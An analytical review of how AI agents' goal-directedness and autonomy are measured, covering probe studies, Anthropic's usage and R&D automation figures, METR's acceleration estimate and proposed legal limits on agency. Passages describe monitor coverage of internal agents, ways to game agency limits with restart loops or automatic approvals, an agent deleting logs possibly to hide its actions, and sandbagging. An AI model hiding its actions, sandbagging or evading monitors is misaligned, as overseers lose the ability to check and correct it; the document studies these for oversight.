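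On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from poor knowledge of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the evidence is moderate. Even an unrelated map would agree with some wrong moves by chance, perhaps a quarter of them if each map has one best move out of four, and in the densest mazes the figure was only 37 per cent. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, with about 87 per cent of them best on the grid and 82.5 per cent best on the map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a vague belief to a single position. The match improved when they allowed several possible positions, but each extra position also gives a move another chance to count as correct.

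Probes could also decode some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, a second probe predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the next five steps correctly in 7 per cent of cases, about 70 times the rate expected from guessing.

A probe can find information about the grid in the model's internal activity, but the model may not use the information there. To test this, Arghal and colleagues altered the activity as if the goal's or the model's position had changed. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. The evidence linking the decoded map to the model's behaviour is therefore still mostly correlational.

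### Who chooses the goal

In each of these studies, researchers had to decide which goals to consider. Orseau and colleagues supplied four balloons as the possible goals, so a triangle that wanted to reach an empty corner would have looked like a clumsy agent or a device. Everitt and colleagues used the goal in the prompt. MacDermott and colleagues' method can search a class of goals for the one that predicts best, but a researcher still has to choose which variables the goals concern.

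The choice of variables can decide the result. If the variables include a system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can say that its goal was to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the variables leave out what the system pursues, the score may be far too low.

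Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. This differs from Timaite and Castelle's view that agency is something people ascribe to each other, because it concerns the mathematics and would hold even if everyone agreed about which systems are agents.

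Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition using the example of a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Nothing the mouse does can bring it closer to cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching desperately, and both score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard think that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle such cases better, because it allows for what an agent is able to do. In this maze, though, the predicted result would equal the random one, so the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. So neither measure detects the searching mouse's goal. But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none, and Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests putting some cheese in the maze and watching what the mouse does.

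Another way to avoid choosing a goal is to compare every system with a single ideal agent. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines the ideal by two drives: curiosity, which leads an agent to situations it predicts badly, and empowerment, which leads it to situations where its actions have many different and predictable effects. Kapelko proposes inferring the reward each system acts as if it were maximising, putting the rewards on a common scale, and measuring the distance between each system's reward and the ideal agent's. This could in principle identify a system that gathers resources and options whatever its goal. However, Kapelko reports no experiments or measured distances and leaves open how much weight each drive should have. The choice of ideal agent is also at least as disputable as the choice of a goal. A system devoted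 single-mindedly to a dull goal might be far from this ideal, although most people would call it highly goal-directed.

### When several goals fit the same behaviour

A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, or food of any kind, or anything yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would still run to it if it could eat the cheese only later, or if someone had replaced the cheddar with cream cheese. One can always describe a goal in more detail, and they see no general way to tell which description is right.

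MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments contain an example. They used a small grid in which a program walks to a goal while avoiding a cliff, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal area. They then scored the best possible policy in two ways, using the goal they had programmed and using whichever goal their search found to fit best:

| Length of the goal area (squares) | Score with the programmed goal | Score with the best-fitting goal |
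|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With the larger areas, the program always walked to the nearest squares, so "reach these particular squares" predicted its path much better than the goal it had been given, "reach any square in the goal area". When the area was a single square, the search produced a lower score than the programmed goal did, because the search can miss the best fit and gives only a lower bound.

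They also prove that the problem is general. If everything a system does to achieve a distant goal works through some intermediate step, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the goal. Suppose an AI agent keeps deleting old log files, which frees the disk space it needs for its work. Its behaviour fits the goal of deleting logs at least as well as the goal of finishing the work. It might also fit the goal of hiding what it has done, which would worry its operators much more.

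Observation alone can't separate these goals, but experiments can separate some of them. The operators could give the agent a much larger disk. If it stops deleting logs, it probably wanted the space. If it continues, they could keep a copy of the logs where the agent can see it but not remove it, and check whether it still deletes the originals. The useless key worked the same way, by breaking the usual connection between keys and doors. No series of experiments will rule out every possible description of a goal, but operators only need to separate the goals that would lead to different behaviour in situations they care about.

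Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal can be read directly from a model's internals. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, and part of what defines a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse hunts for something yellow and the yellow thing is cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe could not tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method, because that method reads the activity of one model while it works and doesn't compare the weights of many models. But it does suggest that a probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on another.

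MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a more serious difficulty with other agents, because its causal diagrams describe one agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each watching the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Interpreting the move requires knowing what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. A tester can replace one mouse with a program whose behaviour is fixed and measure the other, but the result may not hold against an opponent that adapts.

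Rajcic and Søgaard recommend realistic simulations with several agents, in which researchers watch for patterns such as persistence without assuming any inner goal. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence, for example whether an agent that tries the same door 50 times is persistent or stuck. Rajcic and Søgaard think the existing measures aren't fundamentally misguided and can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. For Everitt and colleagues' ratio, that would mean reporting the 0.57 along with the goal in the prompt, the subtasks used to estimate ability, and the result expected from random actions.

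## Measuring autonomy in deployed agents

Experiments on goal-directedness test agents in situations that researchers design. Once people use an agent for real work, its operator can also measure what it does there, and most of these measures concern autonomy. Operators can record how long an agent works before a person steps in and what share of its actions go ahead without human approval. They can also list its tools and permissions, and estimate what share of a job it leads while people supervise.

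These measures all depend on people as well as on the agent. One programmer may let a coding agent work for an hour, while a colleague with the same agent checks every command.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers, made through the interface that other companies use to build on Claude. The researchers couldn't link these calls into sessions. They defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which gave them something to count without having to settle the dispute about what an agent is.

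The study's main measure is turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The headline finding that Claude Code was working on its own for longer therefore applies to a very small share of its use.

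The study also measured how closely people supervised:

| Measure | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Other companies' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

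Experienced users approve individual commands less often than beginners do, but they interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic explains that someone who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Anyone who counted only interruptions would wrongly conclude that beginners gave Claude the most freedom.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Each question ends the turn, so a model that asks when it should scores lower on autonomy than one that guesses and carries on. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that stopping to ask is, in a sense, a form of agency.

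For the other companies' agents, the researchers had Claude rate the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8. Fixing a live application is surely harder, but a person was more likely to be directing it. The ratings therefore measure autonomy separately from competence, as they should, so a high average doesn't show that an agent is capable.

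Anthropic lists many weaknesses in this part of the study. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they relied on Claude's classifications. When they checked some of these against internal data, Claude was nearly always right when it classified no human as involved, but it sometimes classified a human as involved when there was none. This makes agents look more closely supervised than they are. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make agents look less supervised than they are. And because the sample consists of tool calls, an agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single booking. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

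### Why an agent may run for longer

An agent can run for a long time because it is slow. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one of its models produce text 2.5 times as quickly. If producing text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without changing anything the agent did. Splitting the work among several copies of the model also shortens a turn. In 17 per cent of interruptions, users stopped Claude Code because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some turns probably ran long for those reasons.

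A summary statistic can also change because the mix of users changes. Suppose experienced users let one turn in 200 run past 45 minutes and beginners never do. If experienced users account for a fifth of all turns, one turn in 1,000 passes 45 minutes, so 45 minutes is the 99.9th percentile. If the number of turns then doubles and all the new ones come from beginners, only one turn in 2,000 passes 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile falls although nobody has changed their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic names this as a possible cause of the decline.

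It also suggests that people brought hobby projects to Claude over the holidays and then went back to narrower tasks at work. A hobbyist may let an agent rebuild a game overnight, while an employee may ask it to change one form and wait for the result. If so, the length of a turn reflects what people asked for.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the earlier rise, because turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new release. That is reasonable, although the curve would also be smooth if users switched to new models gradually. Data on Claude Code's use by Anthropic staff are better evidence that the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Slowness can't explain a higher success rate. But staff may have learned to give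 better instructions, and Claude judged the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable because the horizon is measured in human working time. The gap therefore isn't evidence of unused autonomy. If Claude works 12 times as fast as a person, for example, a 42-minute turn covers over eight hours of human work, which is longer than the horizon.

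### Scoring the code or the user's role

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score an agent before anyone runs it, when there are no usage records. They inspect the orchestration code that connects the model to its tools and users, and score impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and oversight, meaning how far people can monitor and control it. An inspector might check whether the code confines the agent to a sealed test environment, or whether it makes the agent wait for a person before running a command. The researchers demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications that use it.

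Scoring an agent from its code is cheaper and safer than running an unfamiliar agent to see what it does, but the code only shows what the agent is allowed to do. Two agents with identical code would get the same score even if one used a model that stopped after two steps.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user about preferences and expert questions. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent asks only about risky steps or problems it can't solve. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch and stop the agent but otherwise has no part in the work. Feng and colleagues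 treat the level as a design decision, so a developer can run a very capable model at level 1.

A coding agent that edits files and runs tests in a sealed copy of a company's software can show how the three approaches differ. Ana gives it small jobs and approves every command, so it stops about every 40 seconds. Ben turns on automatic approval and asks it to move the whole program to a new database. It works for 50 minutes and would ask him only before deleting something. The table shows what happens to each measure when Ben takes over from Ana, and then after two further changes.

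| Change | Time between interventions | Code inspection | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben takes over from Ana | Rises from 40 seconds to 50 minutes | Same, since the code is the same | Operator becomes approver |
| The company installs a model that is 2.5 times as fast | Falls to 20 minutes | Same | Still approver |
| The company connects the agent to its live customer database | Probably the same | Impact rises | Still approver |

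If the inspector treated Ben's settings as part of the code, the oversight score would change in the first row too. Connecting the live database is the most dangerous of the three changes, and only code inspection detects it. Usage records can help show whether people are relying on the agent more than they did last month, which code inspection can't do. The levels are the easiest to explain to a customer or a regulator, but they leave out what the agent has access to. None of the three methods measures whether Ben's database works afterwards.

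### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Estimating the share of work that an agent leads requires a list of the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) offers one for AI research. O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, describes computer scientists' work too vaguely to track automation. Epoch AI's researchers listed over sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing it when something breaks, and rated how far current AI automates each one. They called the ratings quite subjective and invited corrections.

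Anthropic adopted their scale. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, and rated each of them every month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings came from internal records, including messages on Slack. The shares for August 2026 were as follows:

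| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, occasional help, or assistance while a person mostly drives | Under 10% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| 4, leads | Most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

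The share that Claude led was under 1 per cent in February. From March to August it was 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent. News reports sometimes overstated this. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude "drives" the work, which leaves out the person who corrects it and approves the result.

The rise also doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. The index reports the share of work above a threshold, which can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose tasks form a bell curve along the scale, with a standard deviation of half a level, and raters choose "leads" for anything above 3.5. If the average task moves from 2.3 to 3.2, less than one full level, the share above the threshold rises from about 1 to 27 per cent. The same curve puts 92 per cent of the work at level 3 or above, close to the real figure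 of just over 90. Another move of equal size would take the led share to 88 per cent. Steady improvement could therefore produce both the sudden rise so far and a much larger one over the next six months, which extending a straight line through the published figures would fail to predict. The curve is only an illustration, and the hardest tasks may well take longer to automate.

#### Claude as the rater

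Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. According to Globaia, they were identical in 59 per cent of cases and within one level of each other in 97 per cent. When two staff members rated the same task, their ratings were identical in only 35 per cent of cases.

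Claude therefore seems to apply the scale roughly as staff would. But agreement within one level isn't precise enough for the headline figure, because collaborating and leading are only one level apart. If a tenth of the work at level 3 really belongs at level 4, Claude leads about 32 per cent. If a quarter of the work at level 4 belongs at level 3, it leads under 20 per cent. The low agreement among staff also suggests that there is often no clear answer.

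Claude and the staff could also make the same mistake. Whoever announces on Slack that an agent has finished an experiment may not mention that someone rescued it twice. As agents write more of the company's records, the records may also cover more of what agents did and less of what people did. Anthropic could test for this by having people watch a random sample of tasks as they happen and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

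The phrase "a person supervises" also needs interpreting at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor read the transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. The flagged transcripts were one or two in every thousand, so people reviewed about one transcript in every one or two million through this system. Researchers also check the work they asked for, which adds to human oversight, but supervision mostly can't mean watching what agents do.

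#### From share of work to speed of progress

Many people care about the index because they want to know whether AI is speeding up its own development. Before the index existed, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless way to measure this, because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI leads one of them. Agents then become cheap enough that the team has them lead 34 small extra experiments it would previously have skipped. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, although people still lead 99 of the original 100.

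Redwood Research made a similar argument about code in 2025. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. The objection applies fully to the index only if Anthropic weights tasks by how many get done. If it weights them by importance or by how much human effort they used to take, extra experiments matter much less, though someone has to choose the weights.

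Even if the 26 per cent is a share of the time the work used to take, it implies little about speed. If Claude completed that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain must come from tasks that people still direct.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure speed more directly. The researchers had access to internal data, unreleased models and staff from August to October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times and 3 times were both plausible. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly through its help to researchers. Anthropic's models had gained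 about 15 points a year until October 2025, and about 29 a year afterwards, on the company's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The scores started rising faster while Claude was still leading under 1 per cent of the work, so the led share is a poor signal of when progress speeds up. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing doesn't prove that AI assistance was already having a big effect. METR (2026) had made a related point in its May review of an Anthropic risk report, objecting that the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. That report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such things hard to judge. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in October,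 in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Globaia reports that including other companies' models lowers the speed-up in scores from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

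The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The six forecasters of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. These inferences rest on METR's estimate, not the index. They also assume that each gain will speed up the next, but writers at the newsletter Scheme point out that a one-time jump would fit the data equally well. The index could help decide between these explanations. If Claude came to lead most of the work and progress stayed at twice its old pace, the self-reinforcing explanation would look much weaker.

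### Limiting agency by law

Anthropic publishes its index to inform people, and the company faces no consequences if the number is too high. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes legally requiring developers to keep an agent's measured agency within limits. These would cover the paper's three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence.

Researchers would measure each dimension from the model's internal activity. They would put the model through scenarios designed to bring out that dimension and train a linear probe, which estimates a property from a weighted sum of the activity. The paper doesn't specify the scenarios, but some possible examples are easy to imagine. For rigidity, an agent that normally writes long reports might get a task that needs a short one. For independence, the instructions might leave out which currency to use,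 so that the agent has to either ask or make a reasonable assumption. For persistence, a website might refuse the agent's login, and the agent could report the failure or look for another way in.

Regulators or operators would then set a "slider" for each dimension, between −1 and 1. One probe reads the current level and another supplies a direction in the model's internal activity along which the dimension changes. At chosen layers of the network, the system makes the adjustment

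new activity = old activity + α × direction

and a controller keeps changing α until the reading matches the setting. If an agent reads 0.6 for persistence and the limit is 0.2, the controller pushes its activity in the direction of less persistence until the reading falls to 0.2. The idea extends earlier work in which researchers used probes to find and alter a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

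With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release and set different limits for different uses. An agent running critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, because it has to be reliable, while a research assistant could be more independent. Regulators could also set a ceiling for every system to prevent society-wide harm. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings in sensitive fields. The paper reports no experiments and says the approach still needs testing, so nobody yet knows whether probes can measure or change these dimensions.

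#### Meeting the limit without reducing the risk

Once a limit has legal force, developers have a reason to optimise for the reading itself, so Goodhart's law becomes a serious concern. The controller would do this automatically, because its job is to bring the reading to the permitted value. The paper argues that a deceptive model would find it harder to manipulate internal measurements than its text. That is plausible, but a lower reading only helps if the behaviour changes with it. When Arghal and colleagues altered a small model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. A persistence slider could have the same problem, and the agent's reading could fall from 0.6 to 0.2 without any change in its behaviour.

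Even if the slider works, a developer can restore the missing agency with code outside the model. Suppose a low-persistence model gives up on 70 per cent of its attempts to get past an obstacle. A few lines of code could restart it each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives up on ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so at least one attempt almost always keeps going. The model still passes its test for low persistence because the added persistence comes from the loop around it.

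Independence is just as easy to move to another part of the system. The developer could have the model ask permission before every step, which would give it a low independence score, and have another program answer "yes". A tired employee who approves everything would have much the same effect. More approval requests could even make real oversight worse if the important ones got lost among the trivial ones.

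A developer could lower a model's measured preference rigidity by training it to be flexible in the situations the test covers. The model might then switch readily between programming styles and report lengths but keep a dangerous preference, such as one for avoiding shutdown. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the test scenarios secret, but would still need to know which preferences to test for.

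A test of the whole system, including its scaffold and any other programs attached, would detect both the restart loop and the automatic "yes". An inspector could block the obvious route to a goal and count how often the system tries again, or check whether a person answered its questions. The inspector would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the scaffold, which for many products happens far more often than changes to the model.

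An agent can also be dangerous with little agency. In Anthropic's study of tool use, moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk, among the highest averages listed, but only 2.9 for autonomy. A person was apparently giving the instructions. The proposal's stricter limits for sensitive fields would not prevent an accident there. An agent that does exactly what it is told can still drop the sodium in water, and one with no fixed preferences may be more willing to do so on request. To reduce that risk, the laboratory would have to restrict what the agent can handle.

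## How to decide whether a judgement should become a measure

Before a regulator caps an agent's persistence, or a company uses a score to choose which agents may work unsupervised, someone has to decide whether the score can replace the judgement behind it. Sometimes it can't, and it is better to leave the judgement as an impression that people explain and argue about. Measurement theory and research on forecasting suggest six tests that a judgement should pass before it becomes a measure.

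### Six tests

The easiest test is whether a different answer would lead anyone to act differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark designers to link what they measure to real uses, because raising a score takes attention and resources. A company that will keep a night supervisor whatever the score has no use for a precise measure of its agents' autonomy. If the company is deciding whether to send the supervisor home, it does need evidence, and it knows that the part of agency that matters is whether an agent can work sensibly for eight hours with nobody there.

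Informed judges should also agree on the clear cases. If one experienced engineer reads a record of an agent's work and calls it competent, and another calls it hopeless, no proxy can match them both. Raw agreement can be misleading, though. Two people who each say "competent" nine times out of ten will agree on 82 per cent of cases even if neither reads anything. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

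kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It is normal for judges to disagree about borderline cases, but disagreement about clear cases often means that they have different properties in mind, such as competence and persistence. They should then judge each property separately.

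Next, the proxy has to match the judges on cases that its designers didn't use to build it, since anyone who tries enough rules on the same cases will find one that fits by luck. Ideally the designers would check the proxy's criterion validity, which is psychologists' term for how well a measure agrees with an accepted standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) leaves criterion validity out of its review because no such standard exists for agency or the other properties it examines. Comparing the proxy with expert verdicts on unused cases is a weaker substitute.

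The proxy must also separate agency from related properties such as knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this requirement to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Suppose two tests of persistence correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with a test of knowledge. Knowledge alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two persistence tests, which leaves little for persistence to explain.

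Many tests of AI probably have this problem, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others. Ren and colleagues, cited by Uuk and colleagues, found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the neighbouring skill separately and adjusting the score, much as Everitt and colleagues did with their block-stacking tasks.

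Someone who disputes the judgement should be able to say beforehand which result would change their mind. A useful answer names a result that their own theory rules out and that would come early enough to leave time for planning. An AI inventing a new science would come too late for much planning. Suppose a sceptic thinks that models only retrieve stored patterns of planning. They might agree to change their mind if one model could solve steadily harder research problems by thinking for longer, with no extra human help. They could also require that running many copies at once helps much less, because a thousand copies might find an answer by luck.

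Finally, the proxy has to stay accurate when people optimize for it. Bean and colleagues note that this is difficult even when everyone is honest, because researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and their methods gradually come to fit it. Uuk and colleagues also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Whether people want a high or low score depends on how it is used. A developer selling agents wants a high score for persistence, but would want a low one if the law capped it. A proxy that one company uses privately to sort its records may be free of pressure in either direction.

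### Judgement against formula

A judgement that passes these tests can become a number, but the number may still be less accurate than the judgement. Psychologists have usually studied this by comparing experts' predictions about people with those of a fixed rule. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the experts or better. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that across 136 studies the rule was almost always equal or better.

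On average, rules are modestly more accurate than human judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found a difference of about 10 per cent in studies of health and behaviour. Rules did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 per cent, depending on the analysis).

The gap looks larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that predictions were less accurate when people combined the information in their heads than when they used a rule. According to the abstract, which Decision Science News reprints, this was true even of experts who knew the jobs, and using a rule improved predictions of job performance by more than 50 per cent. If, for example, the correlation between prediction and performance rose from 0.3 to 0.45, an employer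 would pick the better of two random candidates about 65 per cent of the time instead of 60, assuming normal distributions. That difference matters to a company hiring thousands of people but would be hard to notice in any one choice.

Expert judgement can be useful even when a rule would do better. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) combined 39 studies in which an assessor formed an overall view of each candidate, and found that the assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of job performance.

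A rule can also use expert judgement. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* explains that using a rule differs from relying on an expert's overall judgement in how people combine information. A formula can include an interviewer's subjective score, and experts still need to choose the inputs. For AI agents, engineers could rate planning, recovery from mistakes and honesty in reporting from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula could combine the ratings.

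Forensic psychologists who assess the risk of violence use another compromise, called structured professional judgement. They work through a list of research-backed risk factors and then make the final decision themselves. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that the method's supporters consider it as accurate as a formula and more useful for managing risk, while supporters of formulas have long argued that statistics do better.

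### Whether those results apply to new AI systems

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl's result should hold when only a few outcomes are possible, the data are machine-readable, and people judge the predictions by their average performance. Parole decisions fit these conditions well. The person either reoffends or doesn't, the file contains facts such as age and past convictions, and the parole board wants a low rate of mistakes over many cases.

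Some questions about AI agents suit measurement just as well. A company that gives an agent 5,000 customer requests a week can record whether the agent resolved each one, and it cares mainly about the average. A formula based on past requests would probably predict the agent's success better than a manager's impression.

The question "Is this new model a competent agent?" is much less suited to becoming a measure. A transcript is machine-readable, but someone may have to read it to discover that the agent faked a result, and a formula can't count a trick that nobody has thought of yet. People who worry about losing control of AI may also care more about one disaster than about average performance on a million ordinary tasks.

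A formula learned from last year's agents may not suit this year's. For example, if old agents that ran for hours were usually stuck, the formula will count a long run against an agent. If new agents run for hours because they are doing more work, the formula will score the best of them too low.

The psychologists could also check both the experts and the formula against an independent outcome, such as whether the person reoffended. For agency, the experts' judgement is often the only thing to check a proxy against. The proxy can then be cheaper and more consistent than the experts, but nobody can show that it is more accurate. A company can partly solve this by recording later outcomes, such as whether anyone had to repair an agent's work within a month.

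### Two reviews of existing measures

Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's designers had defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
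| Took at least some tasks from whatever source was convenient | 39.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The reviewers considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that most researchers would accept. The 53.4 per cent may also be too high, because it includes designers who only suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement between reviewers averaged a kappa of 0.524, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many of the best-known tests of agents.

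Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies closer to the question of agency. The studies bear on whether people could lose control of AI and cover eight properties, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Some studies address several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three of the researchers independently rated each pair for three kinds of validity, including content validity, and settled differences by majority vote.

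| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that its probability is low. They add that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody should let a model really escape to see whether it can.

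Three of the studies concern agency, and two of those are METR's work on time horizons. The main paper, by Kwa and colleagues, received "proceed with caution" for construct validity. Two of the three raters judged METR's comparison of horizons across different kinds of work "insufficient". If either had been more lenient, it would also have received "proceed with caution". These ratings shouldn't count heavily against the time horizon itself, because Uuk and colleagues define agency broadly, as acting autonomously, making plans, using tools and pursuing goals. Their criticism applies to anyone who equates competence at long tasks with agency in this broad sense.

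The ratings are also a good example of how hard agreement is to assess. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three on another 29. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree 72.9 per cent of the time. But 78.7 per cent of all ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes agreement by chance very likely, about 64.2 per cent:

(0.729 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) ≈ 0.24

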